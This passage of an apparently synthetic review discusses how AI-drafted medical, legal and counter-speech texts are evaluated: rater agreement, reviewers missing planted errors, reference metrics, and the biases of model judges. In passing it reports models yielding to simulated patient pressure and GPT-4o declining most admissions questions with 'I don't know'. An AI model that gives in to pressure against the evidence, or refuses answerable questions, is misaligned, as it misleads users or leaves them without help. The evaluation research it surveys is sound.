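| Campaigner | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

The fact-checker style was the most readable and least repetitive before and after editing, but it scored lowest on empathy and on challenging the stereotype. The mixed style was the least readable before editing but had the highest ratings on three of the four questions. Choosing a style by readability and repetition alone would have meant picking the fact-checker style and losing most of the empathy.

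The readability gap is partly due to the setup, which required exactly two sentences in every style. In the mixed style, those sentences had to include both the facts and an answer to the stereotype, so they were longer, and the formula rates longer sentences as harder to read. After editing, the mixed style scored slightly better than the campaigner style on Reading Ease but still ranked last on Flesch–Kincaid grade.

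Martone and colleagues also conclude that the mixed style needed the least correction. This is true within each profession, since fact-checkers and NGO workers both changed fewer words in the mixed replies than in replies in their own style. Overall, however, the professionals edited 61% of the 108 mixed replies and 45% of the replies in the fact-checker style, and the average HTER was almost the same (0.21 for the mixed style and 0.215 for the fact-checker style). NGO workers, who edited more often in general, corrected most of the mixed replies.

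Fewer edits do not necessarily mean better drafts, even within a profession. The mixed instructions allowed both facts and sympathy, so fewer sentences broke them and needed editing. For example, the fact-checker deleted a sentence about immigrants' contributions from the Obama reply, but it would have been acceptable in the mixed style.

The ratings also have limits. The questions covered both facts and stereotypes, which the mixed style was meant to address, while the campaigner style was never meant to correct facts. Martone and colleagues tested each style only against the lowest-rated one on each question. The tests therefore do not show that the mixed style beat the fact-checker style on facts or on discouraging agreement, though the paper concludes that it was better at discouraging agreement.

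### The replies nobody edited

The professionals left 130 of the 324 replies unchanged, which is the basis for the claim in the paper's summary that the model wrote adequate replies in 40% of cases. The figure is somewhat more credible because each professional had to find the passages that supported a reply, a closer check than a doctor between appointments is likely to make.

But "unedited" means only that one person accepted the reply, and acceptance depended heavily on who that person was. Fact-checkers left 56% of their mixed replies unchanged and NGO workers 32%, although the same model had written them all under the same instructions. If NGO workers had corrected every reply, the overall figure would probably have been well below 40%. Fact-checkers also tolerated the phrase "it's important to recognize", which shows that NGO workers would have edited some of the replies that fact-checkers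 accepted. Some professionals may also have accepted text they would not have written, as the eye doctors did in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

Martone and colleagues could have tested the claim with data they already had. The Prolific participants rated both edited and unedited replies, but the published results do not separate the two. Asking a second professional to check a sample of the 130 would be a better test, because bystanders cannot be expected to spot a wrong statistic.

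### What the ratings can support

The six volunteers compared only pairs with an HTER of 0.39 or more, because smaller changes were hard to see. This was a reasonable way to spare the raters, but it limits the result to the 78 of the 194 edited replies that the professionals had rewritten most. (The paper's counts for the three styles add up to 64, so it is unclear how many replies each contributed.) Nobody tested whether the other 116 edits improved the replies. Correcting one wrong figure in a 50-word reply gives an HTER of 0.02, so the threshold would exclude the kind of small correction that matters most in a message about a drug dose. Even after heavy rewriting, raters preferred the original about a third of the time.

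Raters also disagreed about individual pairs. The volunteers' kappa was 0.21 overall and 0.00 on naturalness, which means their agreement on naturalness was no better than chance. The preference for edited text on naturalness is therefore evidence about the average, but weak evidence about which edits helped. One volunteer said that both versions usually sounded very natural.

Agreement among the Prolific participants was also low, with an overall kappa of 0.25. It was highest on whether a reply challenged the false claim (0.35) and lowest on whether it challenged the stereotype (0.14). When the team merged the answers into positive and non-positive, kappa on the stereotype question rose to 0.43, so much of that disagreement was about degree. Averages over about 100 replies per style can still establish a gap as large as the one-point difference in empathy between the fact-checker and campaigner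 styles, but not one as small as the 0.06 difference between the campaigner and mixed styles.

Crowd raters are a sensible choice for judging empathy, because these replies have to reach bystanders. They are less suited to judging accuracy. They rated how well a reply challenged the false claim, and a confident reply with a wrong statistic could score well on that. In this study the professionals had already checked the facts, but an evaluation that sent unchecked drafts straight to crowd raters could miss such errors.

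The participants were also guessing how other people would react. Cima and colleagues raise the same concern about their own raters, and they cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues. In that experiment, generic warnings, which would have scored very badly on repetition rate, reduced later hateful posts, while replies that a model had adapted to each post could make the poster more toxic.

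## How far expert judgement can be trusted as the standard

Most of the comparisons so far treat expert ratings as correct and measure how closely a metric matches them. But experts disagree and overlook mistakes, and they may reward text for being long or warm. If their ratings are too inconsistent, a poor match may not mean that the metric is bad.

### How much experts disagree

An, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, put 25 questions from cancer survivors to four chatbots in English and Chinese. Two family doctors, two oncologists and a nurse each rated the usefulness of every answer from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written it. Their ratings agreed only weakly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.27.

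The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the texts. In one common form it is

ICC = V(texts) / [V(texts) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V(texts) is the variance from differences between the texts, V(raters) is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) is all other variance, such as that from two raters reacting differently to the same text. An ICC of 1 means that the raters always agree, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. With an ICC of 0.27, only about a quarter of the variance comes from differences between the texts. The Hong Kong estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.47.

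Unreliable ratings hold down the correlation of any metric with them. The highest correlation that even a perfect metric could expect is roughly the square root of the ICC, which here is 0.52. A metric could therefore never reach the 0.85 that Reiter asks for if the standard were one such expert. Averaging several experts raises the ceiling. The reliability of the average of k raters is

ICC(k) = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

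For five raters this gives 0.65 and a ceiling of about 0.81. Reaching 0.85 would take seven.

The Hong Kong raters may have had a low ICC without being careless, because the chatbots' average scores all lay between 3.6 and 4.2, which left little real difference to detect. Suppose that V(raters) and V(rest) add up to 0.5. If the drafts differ a lot and V(texts) is 1, the ICC is 0.67. If all the drafts are fairly good and V(texts) is 0.2, the same raters get 0.29. Cao and colleagues found this pattern when they compared draft messages to cancer patients. Clinicians' ICC for overall quality was 0.48 on Epic's drafts, which averaged 2.95 out of 5, but 0.22 on the best system's drafts, which averaged 4.39.

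Poor agreement on single answers also matters less when comparing systems. Averaged over 25 questions and five raters, the Hong Kong scores in English were still 3.99 for the best chatbot and 3.61 for the worst, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Expert ratings are harder to defend in mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 model-written replies to fictional messages on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists worked from written descriptions of the points on each scale and trained together for 90 minutes, but their agreement (ICC) still ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. They differed most over replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and least over replies about attention deficit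 hyperactivity disorder, though the gap was only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

Some of the disagreement was a matter of principle. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for how clearly they conveyed their limits, because they did not say outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues regard both positions as legitimate, and argue that averaging them produces a rating that matches neither psychiatrist's judgement.

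### Broad and narrow questions

The Hong Kong experts did much better on safety. They agreed on written criteria beforehand and then classified each answer together. An answer was unsafe if it advised changing treatment without a clinician's authorisation, played down severe symptoms or failed to advise urgent care, recommended unproven therapies in place of standard care, or offered a diagnosis without a suitable disclaimer. A clinical researcher who had not seen the panel's decisions then applied the same criteria to all 250 answers, including 50 that one chatbot wrote later with better instructions. The researcher and the panel agreed on 248, giving a kappa of 0.94. The panel considered 20 answers unsafe, so calling every answer safe would have matched its decisions 92% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

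This suggests that experts rate narrow questions more consistently than broad ones. To answer "How useful is this answer?", each rater must decide how much completeness, tone and caution should count, which involves much more personal judgement than answering "Does it advise a change of treatment?" However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the ICC describes five people working alone and the kappa compares one person with a decision that five people had reached by discussion. An and colleagues also added the reliability checks while revising the paper.

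Narrow questions don't always make experts agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses judgements by 186 doctors for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of models on health conversations. The doctors answered only yes-or-no questions about whether a reply met a given criterion, yet they disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They answered yes 77% of the time, and two doctors answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

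Few of these doctors were consistently strict or lenient, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their answers. They tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies and to split on those in between. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. A hospital could therefore reduce disagreement by showing raters the patient's record, but only slightly, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

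The wording of the criteria may matter more than how narrow they are. The psychiatrists' question about limits was narrow, but it did not specify what a reply had to contain. If Jafari and colleagues had asked whether the reply stated that it came from an AI, the two psychiatrists could hardly have disagreed. They might still have disagreed about whether replies should say so, but a clinic can settle that by policy before anyone rates a draft.

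### Errors that reviewers miss

Even raters who agree may all have missed the same error. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation to test how often doctors miss errors, and reported it in *npj Digital Medicine* under the title *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

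At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty message without edits. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

This makes records of edits harder to interpret, because an untouched draft may be correct or may simply be unchecked. Suppose a clinic's software writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty. Clinicians send 40% of the faulty drafts untouched, as in the simulation, and, to pick a plausible figure, half of the correct ones:

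| | Sent untouched | Edited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct drafts | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

About 8% of the drafts that doctors left untouched are faulty, only slightly below the 10% among all drafts. Edited drafts can also contain errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed the error but at most nine (45%) left the draft untouched, so at least four edited it without correcting the error.

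All the doctors in the simulation worked from drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Two other experiments did compare people's decisions with and without misleading advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct assessments fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The study began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, then gave wrong ones for 12 of 40 mammograms, so these figures may not carry over to practice.

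The other experiment found a smaller problem and a large benefit. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 110 of 736 decisions doctors replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and in 23 they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

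Doctors were much less likely to keep a correct answer when they thought the AI's sources supported its wrong one. The AI was wrong in 48 cases where the doctor had first been right. When doctors thought that none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but these doctors had already written down the right answer. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft has not, and may be easier to mislead. A drafting tool that cites the patient's record may therefore make its errors more convincing.

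### Evidence that review works

Review can also remove a great many errors. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated to a computer. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text, and the doctors then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with the recording and counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, including through billing or legal problems:

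| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes, cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. Human review did help, but most of the improvement came from transcriptionists, whose job was to correct text. The doctors' own review roughly halved what was left. Speech recognition errors are also often easy to see, as when "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated" in one note, while a language model's errors tend to read as smoothly as the rest of the draft.

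Omissions are harder to catch than wrong words in either kind of text because, as O´Kane and colleagues explain, a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. One dictated note prescribed oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

### Length, polish and warmth

Researchers have also asked whether raters reward how a text is written. In Guo and colleagues' review of patient messaging, raters often judged AI replies to be as good as clinicians' or better, and several studies found them more empathetic. The AI replies were also generally longer, which might explain some of the praise. One study in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) is consistent with this. Raters found ChatGPT's replies more empathetic overall than those of plastic surgeons and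 their colleagues, but its brief replies alone were not rated significantly more empathetic.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of having 51 practising lawyers judge legal texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts for 30 tasks, with instructions that set three levels of quality. On some tasks the lawyers scored texts against detailed written criteria, and on others they chose the better of two texts. They chose the text meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but their scores ranked it higher in only 54.2% of pairs (counting ties as half). Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

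But the better texts were usually longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker texts to reverse which text in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that holds for the whole study, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the result for the written criteria. However, a good legal analysis may need more words to cover awkward cases, so some of the preference for longer texts may be sound judgement.

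Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses general preference data in which people leaned only slightly towards longer answers and a more positive tone. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), which covers 288 replies about diabetes, clinicians who did not know the source rated the AI's replies higher, and word count did not explain the gap. Among the clinician-written replies, longer ones scored slightly lower on empathy, by about 0.24 points per 100 extra words. Warmth can also irritate experts. The Hong Kong panel wanted to remove faults such as long-winded, formulaic expressions of empathy.

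Polished writing is a problem mainly when evaluators average different qualities into one score. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI-drafted notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and that averaged ratings did not consistently match clinical safety.

### Patients and clinicians

Patients and clinicians may also rate the same text differently. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), both groups rated consultations with AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients. Most ratings were favourable, but clinicians tended to give higher ratings than patients on the criteria both groups used. Patients were more often neutral about whether the system was honest and would keep their information confidential.

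*Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for people with type 2 diabetes, concludes that patients compare the advice with having no information, while doctors compare it with adequate clinical care. Patients should therefore rate it more generously than doctors do, the opposite of what happened with AMIE. However, the two groups did not rate the same answers, so the study cannot show how far their ratings differ.

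The gap between doctors' and patients' ratings of empathy may not be constant. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* includes a study in which patients and rheumatologists rated the empathy of ChatGPT-4's answers in two languages. In Chinese, both groups rated ChatGPT-4 higher, but the difference was significant only among the rheumatologists. In English, it was significant only among the patients. No simple correction would turn doctors' ratings into patients' ratings, so an evaluator who wants to know how a message feels to patients has to ask them.

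### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to use several raters. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, and by the formula above it would take nine psychiatrists to pass 0.75. Averaging suits comparisons of overall quality, but for finding errors it is better to collect everything that any rater notices, because a dangerous omission matters even if only one doctor spots it. In 33 of the dictated notes, two annotators found 329 errors between them, but only 171 of these were found by both. Only five of the 20 doctors in the simulation caught the missed ketoacidosis. If a quarter of all doctors would notice such an error, a panel of three has a 58% chance of including at least one who does, and a panel of eight has a 90% chance.

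Written criteria have good support when they name things a rater can find in the text. The Hong Kong safety criteria are one example. Another is the checklist of 17 agree-or-disagree items that the same team used for understandability. Two people scored a sample of 50 answers with it and reached an ICC of 0.90. But criteria can miss what makes one text better than another. In about three quarters of the comparisons Yang and colleagues made on single criteria, the better and the worse legal text received the same score. Raters could use the criteria first and then add anything the list leaves out.

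Severity scales, like the one at the University of California, Davis, keep a dangerous error from being hidden by an average. Simple scales seem to work better than fine ones. Two doctors who classified errors in the dictated notes as clinically significant or not agreed 85.7% of the time, though some of that agreement would be due to chance. The psychiatrists' five-point severity scale had an ICC of only 0.19. Their ratings of severity and likelihood were also strongly correlated (r = 0.91), so they were probably recording a single overall impression of risk twice.

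Blinding prevents raters from favouring or punishing a text because they know a machine wrote it. In Hong Kong, an assistant who did no scoring removed chatbots' names and typical formatting and shuffled the answers. But the panel also helped to write improved instructions for the best chatbot and then rated its new answers against the old ones. Average usefulness in English rose from 3.99 to 4.68. The raters were not told which answers were new, but they may have been able to guess, because their instructions required standard sections and a limited length. Raters who had no part in writing the instructions would have given a cleaner test.

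Researchers can estimate how many faults a panel misses by planting some in the drafts, which no measure of agreement between raters can do. Suppose raters find faults in 5 of 100 ordinary drafts but catch 35% of planted faults. A better estimate of the number of faulty drafts is then 5 / 0.35, or about 14. This correction assumes that planted faults are as hard to notice as real ones, so the planted set should include omissions and misjudged urgency as well as misspelled drug names.

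## Scores based on reference answers and on model judges

Expert ratings are slow to collect and, as the disagreements and missed errors show, imperfect. Evaluators therefore look for faster scores that still reflect what a draft says. One kind compares the draft with a text that a professional has written or selected, and the other uses a language model as the judge.

### Comparing a draft with another text

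BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures how much of a draft's wording also occurs in a reference text:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the draft's n-word sequences that the reference contains, and the penalty lowers the score of drafts shorter than the reference. ROUGE, developed for summaries, usually measures how much of the reference appears in the draft. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that appear in the draft, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

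Suppose a clinician's reference answer is "She needed antibiotics because she had pneumonia". A draft that says "meningitis" instead of "pneumonia" names the wrong disease but scores 0.81 on BLEU and 0.86 on ROUGE-1. The draft "A lung infection made the treatment necessary" is correct but scores 0 on both, because it shares no words with the reference.

BERTScore, from 2020, is meant to solve this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. A program matches each word in the draft to the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities. It then does the same from the reference to the draft and combines the two averages. A draft that says "lung infection" should now earn credit when the reference says "pneumonia", but a draft that says "meningitis" probably will too, since meningitis is also an infection.

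SARI, designed for simplified text, compares a rewritten text with both the original and a reference. The score rises when the program keeps, adds and deletes the right words.

All these scores measure closeness to a particular text, so changing that text can change the result. Oliva and colleagues describe a study of news summaries in which replacing the reference summaries with ones written by freelancers improved ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings of faithfulness. The version of ROUGE that best matches people's ratings can also differ between collections of summaries. In one collection of news summaries, ROUGE-4, which counts four-word sequences, was the best match and ROUGE-1 the worst, while a study of another collection found ROUGE-1 the best.

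### Ranking 28 systems

The study by Soni and Demner-Fushman, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in May 2026, shows how much the comparison text matters. The 28 systems had entered a 2025 competition to answer 100 questions that people had posted on public health forums. Each system received the question, a clinician's interpretation of it and an excerpt from a hospital note, and had 75 words in which to reply. Medical students made 8,400 judgements on each of three questions:

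- Does the reply answer the patient's question (yes, partially or no)?
- Does it use the evidence in the note (yes, no, or it contradicts the note)?
- Does it use general medical knowledge (yes, no, or it gives false knowledge)?

In one case, a relative asked whether an 88-year-old woman had needed the antibiotics she received after a head injury. According to the note, a chest X-ray had shown pneumonia and she improved on the antibiotics. One system replied that there was no information about whether they were necessary, and the raters gave it the lowest score for how well it answered the question. Another described the antibiotics as a precaution against infection after the injury, which contradicts the note.

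Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the systems by the students' labels and by each automatic score, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. They combined the labels in two ways, by adding them up and by using a program that estimates how reliable each rater is, so each result is a range:

| Question | Score | Text compared with the reply | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 |
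| Answers the question | ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.41 to 0.44 |
| Answers the question | BLEU | Hospital note | −0.39 to −0.38 |
| Answers the question | SARI | Hospital note | −0.43 to −0.40 |
| Uses the evidence | SARI | Hospital note | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Uses the evidence | BLEU | Hospital note | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Uses general knowledge | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Uses general knowledge | SARI | Hospital note | −0.45 to −0.18 |

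With 28 systems, two unrelated rankings would give a tau between about −0.26 and 0.26 95% of the time, so nearly all these results are too large to be chance. The highest is SARI's 0.66 for using the evidence, but even there SARI puts about 64 of the 378 pairs of systems in the wrong order. The 0.66 is also likely a slight overestimate, because it is the best result from the many scores the study tried.

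SARI changes sign because a reply that repeats the note shares many words with it and counts as using the evidence, but may not answer the patient's question. Systems got low ratings on the first question mainly because they rephrased the note without addressing what the patient had asked. Tuning a system to raise its SARI score against the note would probably make it quote the note more and answer the patient's question less often. The competition's 2026 round still scored answers with BLEU, ROUGE, SARI and BERTScore, among other measures, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026).

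Agreement among the students was low, with a kappa of 0.35 on whether a reply answered the question, 0.22 on evidence and 0.16 on general knowledge. Much of the disagreement on the first was about degree, since counting "partially" as "yes" raised its kappa to 0.55.

This is why Soni and Demner-Fushman claim success at ranking systems but not at checking single replies. A system's rank depends on 300 judgements, so many individual errors cancel out, while the label on one reply depends on three people who often disagree. On general knowledge, even the ranking is uncertain, because the two ways of combining the same labels produced rankings that agreed with a tau of only 0.69.

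A system can also rank well despite writing dangerous replies. In the evidence ranking, a reply earned 1 point for using the note, 0 for ignoring it and −1 for contradicting it. A system that used the note correctly in 90 replies and contradicted it in 10, telling ten patients something false about their care, would score 80, the same as a system that used it in 80 and ignored it in 20.

### Model judges and clinicians

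A model judge can give a score, choose between two texts or say whether a text contains a fault. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used model judges. The median agreement with experts was 83%, the median kappa 0.78 and the median correlation 0.69, but only 10 to 13 studies reported each measure, and they varied widely. Judges did better on well-defined factual checks than on counselling replies. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

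Model judges are attractive because they are fast. *Artificial Authority*, another review, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a model judge took 22 seconds to rate a summary of patient records and physicians took about 10 minutes. The judge's reliability against the physicians was 0.82.

The fairest test of a model judge is whether it agrees with professionals as well as they agree with each other. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to pressure from simulated emergency patients, and two physicians and a panel of three judges labelled 95 conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of how chatbots responded to signs of suicide risk with clinicians' ratings. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) tested a judge of therapy replies, and *PatientAgentBench* (2026)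 covers systems that talk directly to patients. The table also includes the judges of eye-disease answers from the study by Bulla and colleagues.

| Study | What people and judges rated | Judge with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SycoEval-EM* | Giving in to pressure (kappa) | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.94 |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Handling of suicide risk (reliability) | 0.76 with the judge added | 0.77 |
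| Bulla and colleagues | Accuracy (kappa) | 0.75 to 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bulla and colleagues | Completeness (kappa) | 0.44 to 0.47 | 0.57 |
| *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* | Safety (matches the clinicians' majority) | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| *PatientAgentBench* | Six qualities (within one point) | 79% to 93% | 63% to 93% |

Model judges did as well as clinicians when the question was narrow or when they had a reference answer, as for accuracy in the eye-disease study. They did worse on completeness and on the safety of therapy replies. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* fits this pattern. Its judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into the physicians' four categories and agreed with the physicians at a kappa of 0.85.

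Agreement within one point can hide a consistent bias. In *PatientAgentBench*, the judge's scores for clinical safety averaged 0.95 points below the clinicians'. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a bias in the other direction. Two clinicians independently labelled 50 answers, and all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The paper also warns that judges can agree with each other and all be wrong. Since the direction of the bias changes from task to task, a hospital would have to measure it on its own drafts before correcting for it statistically.

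Small disagreements can also change which system ranks first. When Tasneem and colleagues had two model judges rate summaries of radiology reports, the judges flatly contradicted the radiology fellows on only 1% and 3.4% of the rating statements. But the fellows considered GPT-4's summaries the most accurate, while one judge preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's and the other preferred Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

### Missing information

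Omissions are a particular problem for model judges. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested three judges with several kinds of instructions on 540 answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy. Clinicians had already marked what each answer left out and how harmful the omission could be, and by their standard 34% of the answers were incomplete.

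The team measured success by the AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the judges reached 0.49 to 0.56. The best result on a second, larger collection was 0.66, but GPT-4.1 had labelled those answers using the clinicians' criteria. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

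More detailed scoring guides and worked examples made the judges flag more answers, but did not make them better at choosing which answers to flag. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully only 24.6% of the time. One such case would count as agreement if only the verdicts were compared. The clinician objected that the answer did not warn a pregnant woman about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge marked it incomplete for not mentioning pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

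The judges in this study were Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and the medical model OpenBioLLM, all well behind the best current models, so a stronger judge might do better. But a judge also has to identify which omissions matter for the particular patient, and that may depend on information in neither the question nor the answer.

### Law, technical writing and public advice

In law, the results also depend on the task. *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams, had three legal experts mark 50 answers from 0 to 10, and their marks had an average correlation of 0.70. The researchers left out each expert in turn and checked whether that expert or a panel of model judges came closer to the average of the other two. The panel was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. This is good evidence for replacing one marker, but the test favours moderate marks. If the other two experts average 6, a judge who always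 gives 6 comes closer than an expert who varies between 4 and 8, even if the expert is better at recognising the worst answers.

*AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 model-written appeal judgments. The rank correlation was 0.77 on whether the verdict matched but only 0.45 on whether the facts did. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), model judges assessed passages selected to explain human-rights rulings. They reached at most fair agreement with a legal expert and often contradicted one another on the same document, but the study used only 30 documents, too few for a firm conclusion.

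A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the raters or the judge are unreliable. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether model-written analyses of human-rights cases contained each required step. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14, because nearly every analysis contained every step and chance alone would have produced agreement of about 97%. Testing whether a judge can find missing steps would require a set with more of them.

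Some comparisons concern advice to the public. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used questions about statutes that had official answers, and had a judge mark GPT-4o's replies:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The model judge agreed with the human raters on 88.3% of the replies, a kappa of 0.74, compared with a kappa of 0.88 between the two raters. The judge accepted few wrong answers but rejected 15% of those the raters accepted, often because they were true but too vague. The raters were two of the paper's authors, not lawyers. A lawyer might also reject the vague answers, since vague advice about a legal duty can be harmful.

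Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation*, collected 113 questions from applicants to the Krakow University of Economics. Three experts rated the answers from five systems, and the team compared their ratings with ROUGE, BERTScore and a model judge:

| System | Experts | ROUGE | BERTScore | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
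| Bielik (a Polish model) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Balsamski and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores came closest to the experts' scores, though they still differed significantly. Their statistical test checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than the other, so it does not show whether the judge gave higher scores to the better answers. All three automatic scores ranked GPT-4o first, but the experts ranked it fourth.

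GPT-4o replied "I don't know" to 62 of the 113 questions, and the experts gave 64 of its answers the lowest mark, so they probably marked most of the refusals as harshly as they would have marked a false admission deadline. A false deadline is worse for applicants, who could lose a place at the university instead of just having to make another phone call. Neither the experts' averages nor the automatic scores reflect that difference.

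The evidence from technical writing is thinner. de Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025), in *Generative AI for Technical Writing*, had one professional technical writer mark 72 pieces of documentation from a chatbot at Nokia. After allowing for the other measures, the link between the writer's marks and a GPT-4 judge's was 0.27, compared with 0.20 for one measure of shared words, 0.14 for a version of ROUGE-L and −0.33 for BLEU. Because of this adjustment, the figures are not ordinary correlations, and BLEU's negative figure may partly reflect its overlap with the other word-matching scores.

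The writer and the judge both ranked GPT-4 first but disagreed about the order of the other two models. GPT-4 was the judge, so it was scoring its own work in a third of the cases. The judge gave almost every text 0.25 or 0.75, while the writer used the whole scale.

### Order, style and family resemblance

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six model judges on German hospital texts that experts had already rated. They used only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies.

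In one test, six model judges compared discharge summaries by doctors with summaries by a model, seeing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order reversed 17% to 34% of choices, depending on the judge. All six leaned towards the model's text. The experts preferred the doctors' summaries in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with the rest tied. The judge the team chose because it agreed closely with the experts preferred the model's summaries in 33.7% of comparisons. One of the judges had written the model's summaries, but others favoured them more strongly than it did, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of the bias. Pakull and colleagues suspect that judges reward the style that language models share.

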